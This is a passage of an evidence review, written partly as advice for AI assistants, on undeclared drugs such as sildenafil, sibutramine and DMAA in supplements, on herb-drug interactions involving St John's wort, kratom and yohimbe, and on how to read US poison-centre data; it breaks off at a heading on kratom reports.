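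A man who has never been prescribed a nitrate can still suffer the interaction with sildenafil, because nitroglycerin is a standard treatment for chest pain. The guideline allows up to three doses, five minutes apart, if the patient's circulation is stable. Suppose a man takes a "herbal" pill containing hidden sildenafil in the evening and has chest pain that night. If the paramedics ask about Viagra, he will say he hasn't taken any, because he doesn't know what was in the pill, and they may give him nitroglycerin.

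Women face the same danger, and paramedics are probably less likely to ask them about erection drugs. FDA's *Juicy AF! may be harmful due to hidden drug ingredient* (2026) reports undeclared sildenafil in a product marketed for female sexual enhancement.

### Why the people most at risk buy these products

Men who can't take Viagra because of their other medicines may turn to "natural" pills instead. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* makes this point about nitrate users. Nitrate users may therefore be more common among buyers of these pills than among men prescribed Viagra.

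As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 men who want treatment take nitrates. If half of those 50 buy a natural pill, but only a tenth of the other 950 do, there are 25 + 95 = 120 buyers. About 21% of the buyers would take nitrates, compared with 5% of all the men who want treatment.

*Safety of sildenafil citrate* pooled 67 placebo-controlled trials, in which only 16 of the 8,691 men on sildenafil (0.2%) also took a nitrate. The drug's good safety record therefore comes almost entirely from men who were not exposed to its most dangerous interaction. Petrol stations that sell supplements containing hidden sildenafil don't screen out men who take nitrates.

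The FDA also notes in its warnings that people with diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol or heart disease often take nitrates. This can be slightly misleading, because nitrates don't treat diabetes or high cholesterol. Doctors prescribe them mainly for angina and heart failure, which are more common in people with those conditions. Someone with diabetes who doesn't take nitrates doesn't face this interaction in daily life, but could if given nitroglycerin in an emergency.

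### Sibutramine and the trial that ended its use

Sibutramine suppresses appetite by keeping two chemical messengers, serotonin and noradrenaline, active for longer between nerve cells. Noradrenaline also speeds up the heart and narrows blood vessels, so the drug can raise pulse and blood pressure. US regulators approved it for obesity in 1997. *Dietary Supplements as Source of Unintentional Doping* (Kozhuharov, Ivanov and Ivanova, 2022) gives the usual dose as 10 mg a day and the maximum as 15 mg.

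The Sibutramine Cardiovascular Outcomes trial (SCOUT) tested whether sibutramine's benefits for weight outweighed its strain on the heart. It randomly assigned about 9,800 overweight or obese people aged 55 and over, all with cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes or both, to sibutramine or a placebo. Over an average of 3.4 years of treatment, 11.4% of the sibutramine group had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiac arrest, or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.0% of the placebo group. That is one extra event for about every 70 people treated. The extra events were non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, and death rates were similar in the two groups.

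European regulators acted on the result in 2010, as *Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements* recounts.

SCOUT is much better evidence than we have for any other drug commonly hidden in slimming pills, because it had a placebo group and counted events in all participants. But its participants were older and sicker than many people who buy such pills, so we can't use it to estimate the risk for a healthy 25-year-old. It is more relevant to an older buyer with diabetes or heart disease, though that buyer's risk could be higher than the trial found, because participants took a controlled dose under medical supervision.

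Sibutramine also interacts with common medicines. Taking it with an SSRI antidepressant, such as fluoxetine, or with the migraine drug sumatriptan can cause serotonin syndrome, a potentially life-threatening reaction to too much serotonin. Taking it with MAO inhibitors, an older class of antidepressants, can raise blood pressure sharply. A slimming pill may contain both sibutramine and fluoxetine, since FDA found fluoxetine in 17 of the 317 weight-loss products on its list.

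### DMAA, oxilofrine, deterenol and BMPEA

Companies put four less familiar stimulants into products for weight loss and exercise. Doctors have some experience with three of them, because drug companies developed them as medicines. The fourth, BMPEA, has never been tested in a human trial for safety or effectiveness.

DMAA was sold as a nasal decongestant, but its makers withdrew it fairly soon. It widens the airways, affects the heart and raises blood pressure. Doctors have described brain haemorrhage, heart failure, heatstroke and fatal cardiac arrest in people who took it, often around exercise. When regulators moved against DMAA, companies switched to a close relative, DMHA (octodrine), which had also once been a medicine. There is very little data on its effects in people, but animal experiments suggest it may damage the heart.

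Oxilofrine resembles ephedrine, a stimulant that the FDA banned from supplements in 2004. Doctors have used oxilofrine to treat low blood pressure, and manufacturers have put it in cough medicines, so its effects at medical doses are reasonably well understood. But in the laboratory studies that *Notifications and Health Consequences* cites, more than half of the supplement samples contained oxilofrine at concentrations far above those in medicines. Users of such products have suffered vomiting, agitation and cardiac arrest.

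Deterenol, also called isopropyloctopamine, stimulates the beta receptors, through which adrenaline makes the heart beat faster and harder. Doctors used it to treat glaucoma, an eye disease, but that is little evidence that it is safe to swallow before a workout. Most of the serious harms that doctors have linked to supplements containing it involve the heart.

Chemists created BMPEA as a possible replacement for amphetamine. There is some evidence that it affects the heart and blood vessels less than amphetamine does, but it hasn't been tested in human trials, so nobody knows what dose is safe, how it interacts with caffeine, or what it does in someone with high blood pressure.

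Two case reports describe severe harm after people took supplements containing several stimulants. In one, a person had a brain bleed after taking the supplement and exercising. The product contained 290 mg of BMPEA that the label didn't list, far too much to be accidental contamination. In the other, from 2016, a patient overdosed on a supplement containing many stimulants, including DMAA, oxilofrine, BMPEA and caffeine, developed heart problems and died. *Notifications and Health Consequences* attributes the heart damage to deterenol alone, but a single case is weak evidence for blaming one stimulant when the product contained so many.

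Case reports can't show how often such harm happens. Doctors tend to publish unusual and severe cases, and nobody counts the people who took the same product and felt fine. Other cases go unreported because neither the patient nor the doctor suspects the supplement. Emergency-department data cover more patients, but they are also incomplete.

DNP, which isn't a stimulant, may be the deadliest of the drugs in slimming products. It makes cells burn fuel and release the energy as heat, and an overdose can raise body temperature enough to kill. One review found 62 deaths linked to DNP in the medical literature. But sellers mostly offer it openly online, and only six of the European alerts from 2011 to 2022 clearly concerned DNP in a food supplement.

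### How much of the drug is in a capsule

Phan and colleagues found six studies that measured sibutramine per capsule. The median was 8.6 mg, close to the old starting dose, and the middle half of the values ran from 2.7 to 17.8 mg. Many of these capsules contain a working dose of a withdrawn drug. Someone who takes two median capsules a day gets 17.2 mg, which is above the old maximum. Another study estimated that users would take between 4 and 36 mg a day.

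Kozhuharov and colleagues cite a survey with an even wider range. It found sibutramine in 29 of 188 supplements, at concentrations from 0.03 to 132.4 mg per gram. A half-gram capsule would contain 0.015 mg at the lowest concentration, far too little to suppress appetite, and 66 mg at the highest, more than four times the old daily maximum. In the studies they reviewed, DMAA ranged from 1 to 415 mg per gram, or from 0.5 to about 208 mg in a capsule of the same size.

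The dose of hidden sildenafil also varies. Based on Asteggiano and colleagues' rough estimates for two herbal liquids, a 10-gram serving would contain about 4 mg of the drug in one and 520 mg in the other. The highest usual prescription dose is 100 mg. The blood-pressure measurements in healthy volunteers only went up to 200 mg, so they don't show what 520 mg would do.

The amount of a hidden drug can vary even between capsules from one bottle. *Dietary Supplement and Food Contaminations and Their Implications for Doping Controls* (Walpurgis, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes variation between batches, packages and single tablets, including a product sold in Britain in which the amount of a hidden steroid varied widely from capsule to capsule. A product's hidden drugs can also change. Of 28 products in which the FDA found hidden drugs more than once, 19 contained a new one the second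 or third time.

### Mixtures

FDA's list includes six weight-loss products that contained both sibutramine and sildenafil, and European regulators recorded two more. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients* suggests that manufacturers may add sildenafil, which lowers blood pressure, to offset the rise that sibutramine can cause, though nobody has confirmed this. Sildenafil would be a poor safeguard even if the two effects cancelled out on average, because the doses vary so much and it would still interact with nitrates.

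Twelve of the 317 weight-loss products on the list (3.8%) contained sildenafil or an analogue, so a man on nitrates who avoids every "male enhancement" pill could still get sildenafil from a slimming capsule.

Sibutramine is more often combined with phenolphthalein, a laxative that FDA removed from the market in 1999 because it might cause cancer. FDA found phenolphthalein in 75 of the 317 weight-loss products. It can also disturb the heartbeat, which makes it risky to combine with sibutramine, a drug that already strains the heart.

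Tests of one ingredient may not predict the effect of a mixture. For example, a review of 23 human studies concluded that synephrine, a stimulant from bitter orange, doesn't significantly raise pulse or blood pressure. Yet reports of chest pain, fainting and palpitations increased as more people took it. *Notifications and Health Consequences* attributes the increase to the other stimulants usually combined with synephrine in weight-loss products, and notes that synephrine with caffeine does strain the heart, both at rest and during exercise. This explanation is plausible, but reports would also have increased because more people were taking synephrine.

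### How likely is serious harm?

A healthy young man who unknowingly takes an ordinary dose of sildenafil has a low risk of serious harm. In trials, 12% to 20% of users had headaches and 10% to 15% had flushing, according to *Sildenafil as an Emerging Analgesic*. The paper also reports that pooled data on more than 14,000 men showed no causal link between approved doses and major cardiovascular events. *Erectile Dysfunction*, a 2026 review, also concludes that randomised trials have not shown a higher risk of heart attack.

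Trials of this size would probably have detected serious cardiovascular harm if it affected one user in a hundred, but not if it affected one in many thousands. So the chance of such harm is very likely below 1%, and may be far lower. This estimate doesn't cover large overdoses, which make a painful and lasting erection (priapism) more likely, analogues that nobody has tested in people, or young men who also use poppers. In one survey of adults aged 18 to 30, 21.5% had used PDE5 inhibitors recreationally, and more than half of those had combined them with alcohol or other drugs.

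Hidden sildenafil is a much greater danger to a heart patient on nitrates. Judging by Webb and colleagues' trials, a large fall in blood pressure is likely, but how often that leads to a heart attack or death is unknown. None of the 16 nitrate users in the pooled sildenafil trials reported low blood pressure as a side effect, but with so few men the real rate could still be as high as one in five. Sildenafil's post-marketing database includes 478 patients who also took nitrates, and 11% of them had events caused by low blood pressure. That 11% isn't the rate among everyone who takes both drugs, because people enter such a database mainly when something has gone wrong.

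The largest study comes from Sweden. *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024* describes 5,710 men with a previous heart attack or artery-opening procedure who had received at least two prescriptions for each type of drug. Over a median of 5.9 years, their risk of death was 39% higher and their risk of a heart attack 72% higher. A sudden collapse in blood pressure probably explains little of this, because few of the events came within 28 days of a pharmacy dispensing the PDE5 inhibitor, and non-cardiovascular deaths rose by 40%, at least as much as cardiovascular deaths.

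The Swedish results suggest that most men who have both a nitrate and a PDE5 inhibitor at home don't die from combining them. But these men knew they had a PDE5 inhibitor and could take it well apart from their nitrate. Someone with a spiked herbal pill doesn't know to do that, so his risk from each dose is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

SCOUT gives a rough estimate of the risk from hidden sibutramine for older, high-risk patients. At medical doses, there was about one extra heart attack, stroke or similar event per 70 of these patients over 3.4 years. The risk is probably much smaller for a healthy young person who takes the same dose for a few weeks. No defensible risk estimate exists for DMAA, oxilofrine, deterenol or BMPEA in either group, because there are no large trials, doses vary several hundredfold, and nobody knows how many people have taken them.

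## Which herbs interact with medicines?

Even an accurately labeled supplement can be dangerous when taken with a medicine. An assistant can help more here than with hidden drugs, because if the user names both the herb and the medicine, it can look for a known interaction. The hard part is distinguishing the few well-established interactions from the much larger number of theoretical ones.

### Changed levels and combined effects

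A herb can change how much of a medicine reaches the blood. Enzymes in the liver and gut wall, mostly from a family called cytochrome P450, break medicines down. *Clinical relevance of St. John's wort drug interactions revisited* (Nicolussi, Drewe and colleagues, 2020) reports that this family processes more than half of all drugs in use. One member, CYP3A4, accounts for many of the interactions below. The gut wall also contains a pump, P-glycoprotein, which pushes some medicines back into the gut before they reach the blood.

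A simple formula shows how these changes combine:

exposure = dose × fraction absorbed ÷ clearance

Exposure is the total amount of medicine in the blood over time, and clearance is how fast the body removes it. If a herb doubles clearance, exposure halves. If it also cuts the fraction absorbed by a fifth, exposure falls to 40% of its usual level, and the medicine may stop working. A herb that blocks the enzymes that break down a medicine raises exposure instead.

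A herb can also act on the same part of the body as the medicine without changing the medicine's level. The effects may add up, as when a nitrate and hidden sildenafil both widen blood vessels, or they may cancel out, as when a stimulating herb works against a blood-pressure medicine.

It is much easier to prove that a herb changes the level of a medicine in the blood than that it adds to the medicine's effects. Researchers can measure a fall in exposure quite precisely with blood samples from a dozen volunteers. But they can't ethically give people a combination that might stop their breathing, so the evidence for added effects often comes from case reports.

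### How St John's wort speeds up the removal of medicines

St John's wort is a flowering plant that people take for depression, and it may well help some of them. *Defined Natural Products as Adjunctive Therapies* cites 18 placebo-controlled trials in which people on the herb were about 1.5 times as likely to improve as those on placebo, although large US trials found no advantage.

St John's wort contains hyperforin, which binds to the pregnane X receptor, a protein that detects foreign chemicals in the cell. The receptor then attaches to DNA and switches on the genes for CYP3A4 and P-glycoprotein, so the cell makes more of both. This process is called induction. According to *Commonly Used Dietary Supplements on Coagulation Function during Surgery*, St John's wort roughly doubles CYP3A4 activity, which would halve exposure to a medicine that only CYP3A4 removes.

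Measurements in transplant patients fit that estimate. Ciclosporin stops the immune system from attacking a transplanted organ. When 11 kidney-transplant patients took 600 mg of St John's wort extract a day for two weeks, their dose-corrected ciclosporin exposure fell by 46%. Their doctors raised the median daily dose from 2.7 to 4.2 mg per kilogram of body weight, making the first increase three days after the patients started the herb. In a similar trial with ten patients, exposure to tacrolimus, another transplant medicine, fell by 58%.

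In the tacrolimus trial, the effect of St John's wort also continued after patients stopped taking it. They needed a median of 4.5 mg of tacrolimus a day before the herb, 8.0 mg while taking it, and 6.5 mg two weeks after stopping. Stopping is also risky, because the level of the medicine rises as the extra enzyme disappears, and too much ciclosporin or tacrolimus can damage the kidneys. A transplant patient who already takes the herb should call the transplant team the same day rather than stop without telling them.

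Case reports show that St John's wort can lead to organ rejection when nobody adjusts the ciclosporin dose. Nicolussi and colleagues describe two heart-transplant patients who had been stable on ciclosporin until they took 900 mg of the extract a day. Their ciclosporin levels fell, and biopsies confirmed that their bodies had begun to reject the new hearts. The levels recovered once they stopped taking the herb. A liver recipient also had severe rejection, and two kidney recipients had ciclosporin levels too low to protect the organ. The evidence for this interaction is about as strong as for any herb, because it includes controlled measurements, a known mechanism and recovery after patients stopped taking it.

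St John's wort lowers the levels of other medicines by as much or more. In a study of healthy volunteers described in *Pharmacokinetic Interactions between Herbal Medicines and Drugs*, two weeks of the herb cut exposure to indinavir, an older HIV drug, by 57% and its level eight hours after a dose by 81%. Low levels between doses can allow HIV to multiply and become resistant. *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs* reports that exposure to the sedative midazolam and the cholesterol drug simvastatin often falls by more than 50%. There is less evidence for cancer drugs. *Herb-anticancer drug interactions in real life based on VigiBase* identifies reports in the World Health Organization's database involving everolimus and nilotinib, both of which CYP3A4 breaks down.

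### Does the type of extract matter?

St John's wort extracts with little hyperforin seem to interact much less. Nicolussi and colleagues list seven studies in which people took between 0.12 and 3.5 mg of hyperforin a day, and none found a clinically relevant interaction, even with ciclosporin. A standard 900 mg dose of a hyperforin-rich extract supplies about 40 mg. The review's lead authors work for Max Zeller Söhne, a herbal-medicine company, so they have an interest in showing that some extracts are safe. But their conclusion fits the mechanism, and the case reports all involved hyperforin-rich products.

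Buyers can't easily tell whether a St John's wort product is low in hyperforin. An analysis of 33 German products found from less than 0.5 mg to 13 mg of hyperforin per unit. Manufacturers usually standardise their products by a different substance, hypericin, which doesn't activate the receptor involved in these interactions. An assistant should assume that a product interacts with medicines unless the user can show that it is low in hyperforin.

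### Contraceptives

*Co-administration of St. John's wort and hormonal contraceptives* (Berry-Bibee, Kim and colleagues) reviews four trials, all of the combined pill and none with more than 18 women. In three of them, more women had breakthrough bleeding (bleeding between periods) when they added St. John's wort to the pill. In the first, 7 of 12 women bled with the herb and 2 on the pill alone. In the second, 9 of 16 bled with the herb and 5 without it. In the third, *Interaction of St John's wort with low-dose oral contraceptive therapy*, 6 of 17 women bled on the pill alone, 13 when they took the herb twice a day, and 15 when they took it three times a day. The fourth trial reported no bleeding, but the women took the herb for only two weeks.

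Bleeding suggests that hormone levels have dropped, but it doesn't show that the pill has failed. The evidence on ovulation is mixed. In one trial, six of 16 women probably ovulated when taking the herb and one did without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Two other trials found no change in ovulation. Exposure to the hormones fell by about 13% in one trial, and exposure to one of the two hormones fell by more than 40% in another.

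None of the trials measured pregnancies. In 2014, the UK medicines regulator described 15 unintended pregnancies that doctors suspected were linked to the combination, 11 in women taking the pill and four in women with hormonal implants. Some women become pregnant on the pill anyway, so those 11 cases prove little, but the other four are harder to dismiss because implants very rarely fail.

In its 2024 criteria, CDC, the US public health agency, says that the advantages of the pill or implant generally outweigh the risks for a woman who takes St John's wort. For a woman who takes the antibiotic rifampin, which also induces CYP3A4, CDC says that the risks of the pill usually outweigh the advantages. An assistant should tell a user that the herb may make her pill less reliable, but it should not say that the pill will fail.

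### Anticoagulants

Anticoagulants prevent blood clots, so a patient whose drug level drops may have a stroke. In *Effects of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) on the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*, Scholz, Liakoni and colleagues (2021) gave 12 healthy volunteers a dose of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban before and after two weeks of St John's wort. Exposure to the drug fell by 24% and its anticoagulant effect by 20%. Another trial found a 25% fall in exposure. Scholz and colleagues didn't think the result justified a ban, but they advised patients to avoid the combination or have blood tests. Doctors don't routinely test how well rivaroxaban is working, so a 20% loss could easily go unnoticed.

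Patients on the older anticoagulant warfarin have regular blood tests to measure their INR, a number that rises as the blood takes longer to clot. Doctors usually keep it between 2 and 3. *St John's wort (Hypericum perforatum)* (2002) reviewed published cases and reports to European regulators and concluded that the herb reduces warfarin's effect.

Many other herbs are said to affect warfarin. *Updates on the Clinical Evidenced Herb-Warfarin Interactions* graded 38 of them and rated only four "highly probable": St John's wort, danshen (a Chinese sage root), cranberry and soya. It rated three more "probable", ten "possible" and 21 "doubtful". Even a "highly probable" rating doesn't mean that good trials have confirmed the interaction. *A systematic review of the pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic interactions of herbal medicine* (Choi, Oh and Jerng, 2017) found just nine randomised trials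 of herbs with warfarin, most of them poorly conducted.

Case reports are weak evidence of an interaction because the INR drifts for many reasons, including diet, illness and missed tablets. *Interactions between Natural Health Products and Oral Anticoagulants* describes seven Italian patients whose INR fell after they started a herbal product. Reviewers rated six of the cases only "possible". The INR recovered after the patients stopped the herb, but their doctors had also raised the anticoagulant dose, which alone could explain the recovery.

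*Do Herbal Formulas Influence the International Normalized Ratio of Patients Taking Warfarin?* compared 45 hospital patients who received prescribed herbal formulas with 41 who didn't and found no significant difference in INR or adverse events. The study was too small to show that any particular herb is safe to take with warfarin, but it is some evidence against assuming that every herb interacts with it.

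Ginkgo's reputation for interacting with medicines is stronger than the evidence supports. There are a few reports of bleeding in people who took it with warfarin. *Pharmacokinetic Interactions between Cardiovascular Medicines and Plant Products* describes a study in which taking a standard ginkgo extract for 14 days changed neither the level nor the effect of warfarin in young men. Hoerr, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Single and Repeated Doses of EGb 761® do not Affect Pharmacokinetics*, found that the same extract had no effect on rivaroxaban in 41 volunteers. But the extract's manufacturer ran that trial, and short studies in healthy people can't rule out rare bleeding in frail patients.

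Laboratory results can be misleading in the same way. Amentoflavone is the ginkgo compound that blocks the P450 enzymes most strongly in a test tube, but manufacturers remove it when they make the standard extract.

### Antidepressants

St John's wort slows the reabsorption of serotonin by nerve cells, as SSRI antidepressants do, so taking both may raise serotonin too much. Maldonado-Puebla, Choudhury and Carr (2025), in *The Effects of St. John's Wort and its Interactions with SSRI's*, warn that this can cause serotonin syndrome, which hidden sibutramine can also cause when taken with SSRIs. Symptoms include agitation, sweating, tremor, muscle jerks and fever.

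The evidence that St John's wort can cause serotonin syndrome when combined with medicines that raise serotonin comes from case reports and a plausible mechanism, not controlled trials, and nobody knows how often the combination causes harm. *Drug-associated serotonin syndrome in elderly patients* cites a rate of 7 to 19 in every 10,000 people taking such medicines. Adding St John's wort probably raises the risk, but even at several times that rate, most people would be unharmed. AI assistants should still warn about the combination, because serotonin syndrome can kill and people with depression are the most likely to take both. Assistants should also tell them not to stop a prescribed antidepressant suddenly to switch to the herb.

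### Yohimbe and kratom

Yohimbe, the bark of an African tree, is an ingredient in some sexual enhancement and weight-loss products. Its main active substance, yohimbine, can raise blood pressure because it blocks alpha-2 receptors, which normally limit the release of noradrenaline. The blood-pressure medicine clonidine works by stimulating the same receptors, so yohimbine directly opposes it. Yohimbine can also counteract other blood-pressure medicines by raising blood pressure. The evidence comes mostly from small human studies of purified yohimbine, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in someone who takes a yohimbe capsule with their usual tablets.

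Kratom, the leaf of a Southeast Asian tree, contains substances that act on the same receptors as opioids. Taken with opioids, alcohol or benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam), it can add to their effect on the brain and slow or stop breathing. It may also raise the level of the other drug in the blood.

The evidence on kratom comes from poison centres rather than trials. In *Increases in Kratom-Related Reports to Poison Centers*, Towers, Thomas and colleagues compared US reports of kratom alone with reports of kratom plus other substances. Each year from 2015 through 2025, 57% to 66% of the combined cases had a serious outcome (anything from pronounced symptoms to death), compared with 41% to 49% of the kratom-only cases. Most of the deaths involved another substance, often an opioid.

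Kratom may not have caused all of this extra harm. Opioids and alcohol can kill without it, and the poison centres couldn't determine which substance did the damage. Suspected suicide attempts also made up 23% of the combined cases but only 6% of the others, and people who intend to harm themselves are likely to take larger doses. Even so, the combination could kill and the mechanism is well understood, so an assistant shouldn't wait for a trial before warning people. Products with concentrated 7-hydroxymitragynine, a strong opioid-like substance that sellers market as kratom, are probably even more dangerous.

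### How many people combine them, and whom they tell

Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 658 patients with long-term illnesses at two Vietnamese hospitals for their paper *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*. About two-thirds were 60 or older, and nearly half took at least five prescription drugs. An interaction checker flagged at least one herb-drug combination for 100 of the 320 patients who used herbs (31.3%), or 15.2% of all patients.

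The flags are possible interactions, not injuries, and green tea alone accounted for about a quarter of them. The figure may also leave out some real interactions, because 135 of the herb users took at least one plant that none of the checkers covered.

Only 13 of the 320 herb users (4%) had told a health professional about their herb use. The most common reason for not telling, given by 52.8%, was that herbs are natural and therefore safe. 45.3% saw no possible interaction, 35.5% said that nobody had asked, and only 14.7% feared disapproval. Herbal medicine is part of everyday life in Vietnam, and the survey counted plants from home gardens, so the share who stay silent is probably lower in many other countries.

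A doctor who knows that a patient takes a herb may still prescribe a medicine that interacts with it. Berry-Bibee and colleagues cite an American study of visits at which the doctor had recorded the use of St John's wort. In nearly 28% of those visits, the patient also received a prescription for a medicine that could interact harmfully with it. "Talk to your doctor" is therefore incomplete advice, because the user also needs to know which herb and which medicine to mention.

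### Why interaction checkers disagree

If an assistant looked up a herb and a medicine in a checker, a database that lists interactions and grades their severity, the answer would depend heavily on which checker it used. Phan and colleagues ran their patients' herbs and medicines through four well-known checkers, which together flagged 120 different pairs. Only two pairs appeared in all four checkers, and 104 (86.7%) appeared in just one.

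The checkers also graded severity differently. Micromedex rated 11 of its 64 flags as major, while Stockley's rated none of its 29 as major and 26 as minor. By a standard measure of agreement, the four agreed less often than they would have by chance. That somewhat overstates their disagreement, because the comparison left out every pair that all four considered harmless.

Interaction checkers also disagree about conventional drugs. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* compared three checkers and found that all three flagged only 318 of 1,684 interactions (18.9%). One rated 37.4% of its flags as severe and another 0.9%. The problem is worse for herbs because products vary widely and there are few trials. Each database's editors have to decide whether a test-tube result or a single case report is enough for a listing. Langley, Rillamas-Sun and colleagues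 (2024), in *Validation and Utility of Drug-Nutrient Interaction and Dietary Supplement Mechanistic Activity*, noted that nobody had assessed how reliably any of the supplement databases interpret their data.

If an assistant repeated every flag from the Vietnamese study, it would give about 25 lesser warnings for each major one, and a reader could easily miss the major one. But a herb and a medicine may still be unsafe together when an interaction checker doesn't flag them, since its database may not cover the herb.

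### Which interactions to raise

The ranking below is a judgement based on how bad the harm is, how good the evidence is and whether the user would notice the harm in time. An answer about one of these herbs should always mention the medicines listed with that herb.

1. **St John's wort with transplant medicines.** The body may reject the organ. Controlled trials and case reports support this.
2. **Kratom with opioids, benzodiazepines or alcohol.** Breathing may slow or stop. The evidence is the mechanism and poison-centre reports.
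3. **St John's wort with HIV or cancer medicines that CYP3A4 breaks down.** Treatment may fail. There are controlled trials for HIV drugs, but mostly case reports for cancer drugs.
4. **St John's wort with anticoagulants, and danshen with warfarin.** St John's wort can leave a patient unprotected against clots, while danshen can cause bleeding. The rivaroxaban evidence comes from controlled trials, and the warfarin evidence relies more on case reports.
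5. **St John's wort with antidepressants.** Serotonin syndrome is rare but can be fatal. The evidence is the mechanism and case reports.
6. **St John's wort with contraceptive pills or implants.** Small trials show more bleeding with the pill, and case reports describe pregnancies with both.
7. **Yohimbe with blood-pressure medicines, especially clonidine.** Blood pressure may rise. The evidence is mostly from small studies of purified yohimbine.

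Most other warnings would be unhelpful. A woman with an intrauterine device doesn't need to hear that St John's wort weakens contraceptives, because CDC places no restriction on that combination. Someone who drinks an ordinary cup of green tea with a statin doesn't need a paragraph about liver enzymes. For a warfarin patient, suggesting an extra INR test after starting or stopping any herbal product is more useful than listing the 21 "doubtful" herbs, because the test would catch a real interaction whether or not an interaction checker lists it.

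## What do poison-centre and emergency data show?

Much of what doctors know about kratom and other risky supplements comes from calls to poison centres and visits to emergency departments. Poison-centre totals include many people who had no symptoms, and both kinds of data leave out cases in which nobody suspected the supplement. Headlines often wrongly present these numbers as counts of people harmed.

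### How a call becomes a record

US poison centres give free advice by telephone, at any hour, to anyone worried about a possible poisoning. Many callers are parents, and others are doctors and nurses. In 2024, 24% of cases came from healthcare facilities, according to the centres' association, America's Poison Centers (2026). The specialist who takes the call records the patient's age, the substance, the reason for the contact and what happened next. The centre then uploads the record to the National Poison Data System (NPDS). In 2022 the typical interval between uploads was under five minutes (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023, *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System® (NPDS)*).

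An exposure report means only that someone's actual or suspected contact with a substance led to a consultation. The substance doesn't have to be toxic, and nobody has to feel ill. For example, a call from a parent who found a toddler chewing a vitamin gummy counts as an exposure report.

At the end of the case, the specialist grades the outcome. Towers and colleagues give the definitions:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
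|---|---|---|
| No effect | No symptoms | A child who swallows a vitamin and stays well |
| Minor | Slightly bothersome symptoms that pass quickly | A fast pulse without low blood pressure |
| Moderate | Pronounced, prolonged or body-wide symptoms that usually need treatment but don't threaten life | Low blood sugar with confusion |
| Major | Symptoms that threaten life or cause significant disability or disfigurement | A prolonged seizure |
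| Death | The person died | |

Researchers often group moderate effects, major effects and deaths together as "serious" outcomes, so a serious outcome is usually not a life-threatening one.

A team of toxicologists reviews each death and judges how much the exposure contributed to it. Gummin and colleagues report that reviewers considered 2,622 (80.6%) of the 3,255 deaths in the 2022 data related to the exposure. A raw count of deaths can therefore include some that the substance didn't cause.

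### Supplements among 2.4 million cases

In May 2026, the association released its report on 2024. Poison centres handled 2,418,426 cases that year, of which 2,092,689 were human exposures. Most of the others were requests for information.

National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* records 59,575 entries for dietary supplements, herbal products and homeopathic remedies, which form a single category, in exposures among children aged five and under. That was 6.9% of the total for the age group and ranked fifth, behind cleaning products, painkillers, cosmetics and small objects such as toys. Vitamins are a separate category, with another 40,343 entries. Among adults, each of the two categories had fewer entries than pesticides, which ranked tenth with 39,152.

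The child cases are mostly harmless. Across all substances, 1.5% of children under six had a moderate, major or fatal outcome, compared with 18% of adults. An average over all ages would therefore understate the risk to an adult who has just taken a weight-loss pill.

### Is an exposure an injury?

The best-known study of poison-centre calls about supplements covers 2000 through 2012, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Drug Topics' *Increased Poison Center Calls Due to Supplements* reports 274,998 exposures, or about 58 a day, with 70% of them in children under six.

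The number of exposures per 100,000 people rose by 46.1% from 2000 to 2002, fell by 8.8% by 2005, and rose by another 49.3% by 2012. Overall, the rate roughly doubled (1.461 × 0.912 × 1.493 = 1.99). The researchers attributed the temporary fall to the FDA's ban on ma huang, a herb that contains ephedrine. But ma huang exposures began to fall in 2002, two years before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole decline.

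The supplement industry objected to the alarm that followed. Kingston, Wong and Khan (2017), in *Comment on "An Increase in Dietary Supplement Exposures"*, pointed out that an exposure is not an adverse event. They also complained that 36% of the data concerned homeopathic products, which FDA regulates as drugs, and that the "serious" outcomes included moderate ones. Without the moderate outcomes, the share of serious outcomes falls from 4.5% to 0.2%. Wong works for the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement trade association, but the letter's main point is correct.

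The outcome data support the objection much better for children under six than for everyone else. The 4.5% amounts to about 12,400 serious outcomes, and 95% of these were in people aged six and over. That is about 11,800 among roughly 82,500 people, or 14%. There were about 600 among the roughly 192,500 younger children, or 0.3%.

Moderate effects should be counted because they usually need treatment. Counting only major effects and deaths would lower the figure for people aged six and over to below 1%. Kingston and colleagues give "mild, self-limiting tachycardia" (a fast pulse) as an example of a moderate effect, but a fast pulse without low blood pressure is the standard example of a minor one.

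Adults rarely call a poison centre unless they already feel ill, so the 14% isn't the risk of taking a supplement either.

Severity also varied widely between products. Of 1,818 exposures to yohimbe, the bark that can raise blood pressure, 26.8% led to moderate effects and 1.3% to more severe ones. Together, that is about six times the share of exposures to all supplements that led to moderate or worse effects. Some of this harm may have come from hidden drugs, because sellers often spike the kinds of product that contain yohimbe.

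Wong also argued in Natural Products Insider's *Poison control center reports* that a rise in calls means little without sales figures. For example, reports of children swallowing melatonin, a sleep aid, increased by 37.9% between 2019 and 2020, while sales increased by close to 40%. Sales alone could explain that year's rise in reports.

Over the longer period, her figures are less convincing. Melatonin reports in children increased by 530% in ten years, to 6.3 times the original number, while the share of adults who used it rose from 5% to 11%, or 2.2 times. The number of child reports per adult user therefore nearly tripled, so growth in the number of users can't explain the whole increase. Heavier use, gummies that look like sweets, or more willingness to call could each explain the rest.

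### Older children

HealthDay (2025) reports on a newer study, in which Matthew Ruge and colleagues examined 1,541,565 exposures among children aged 6 to 12 from 2000 to 2023. Of these children, 5.0% had moderate effects, 0.3% had major effects, and 95 died. The rate of exposure rose by 53.8% over the period.

Nearly half of the exposures (48.6%) were medication errors, such as a wrong dose. Suspected self-harm accounted for 4.7% of exposures overall but 25.8% among 12-year-olds. Children with suspected self-harm were about eight times as likely to have a serious outcome as children exposed for other reasons. The totals combine medicines, supplements and recreational drugs, so they can't show how dangerous supplements are. The self-harm figures show that by the age of 12 a child may be taking something on purpose, which a parent who worries only about accidents could miss.

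### Kratom reports from 2015 to 2025

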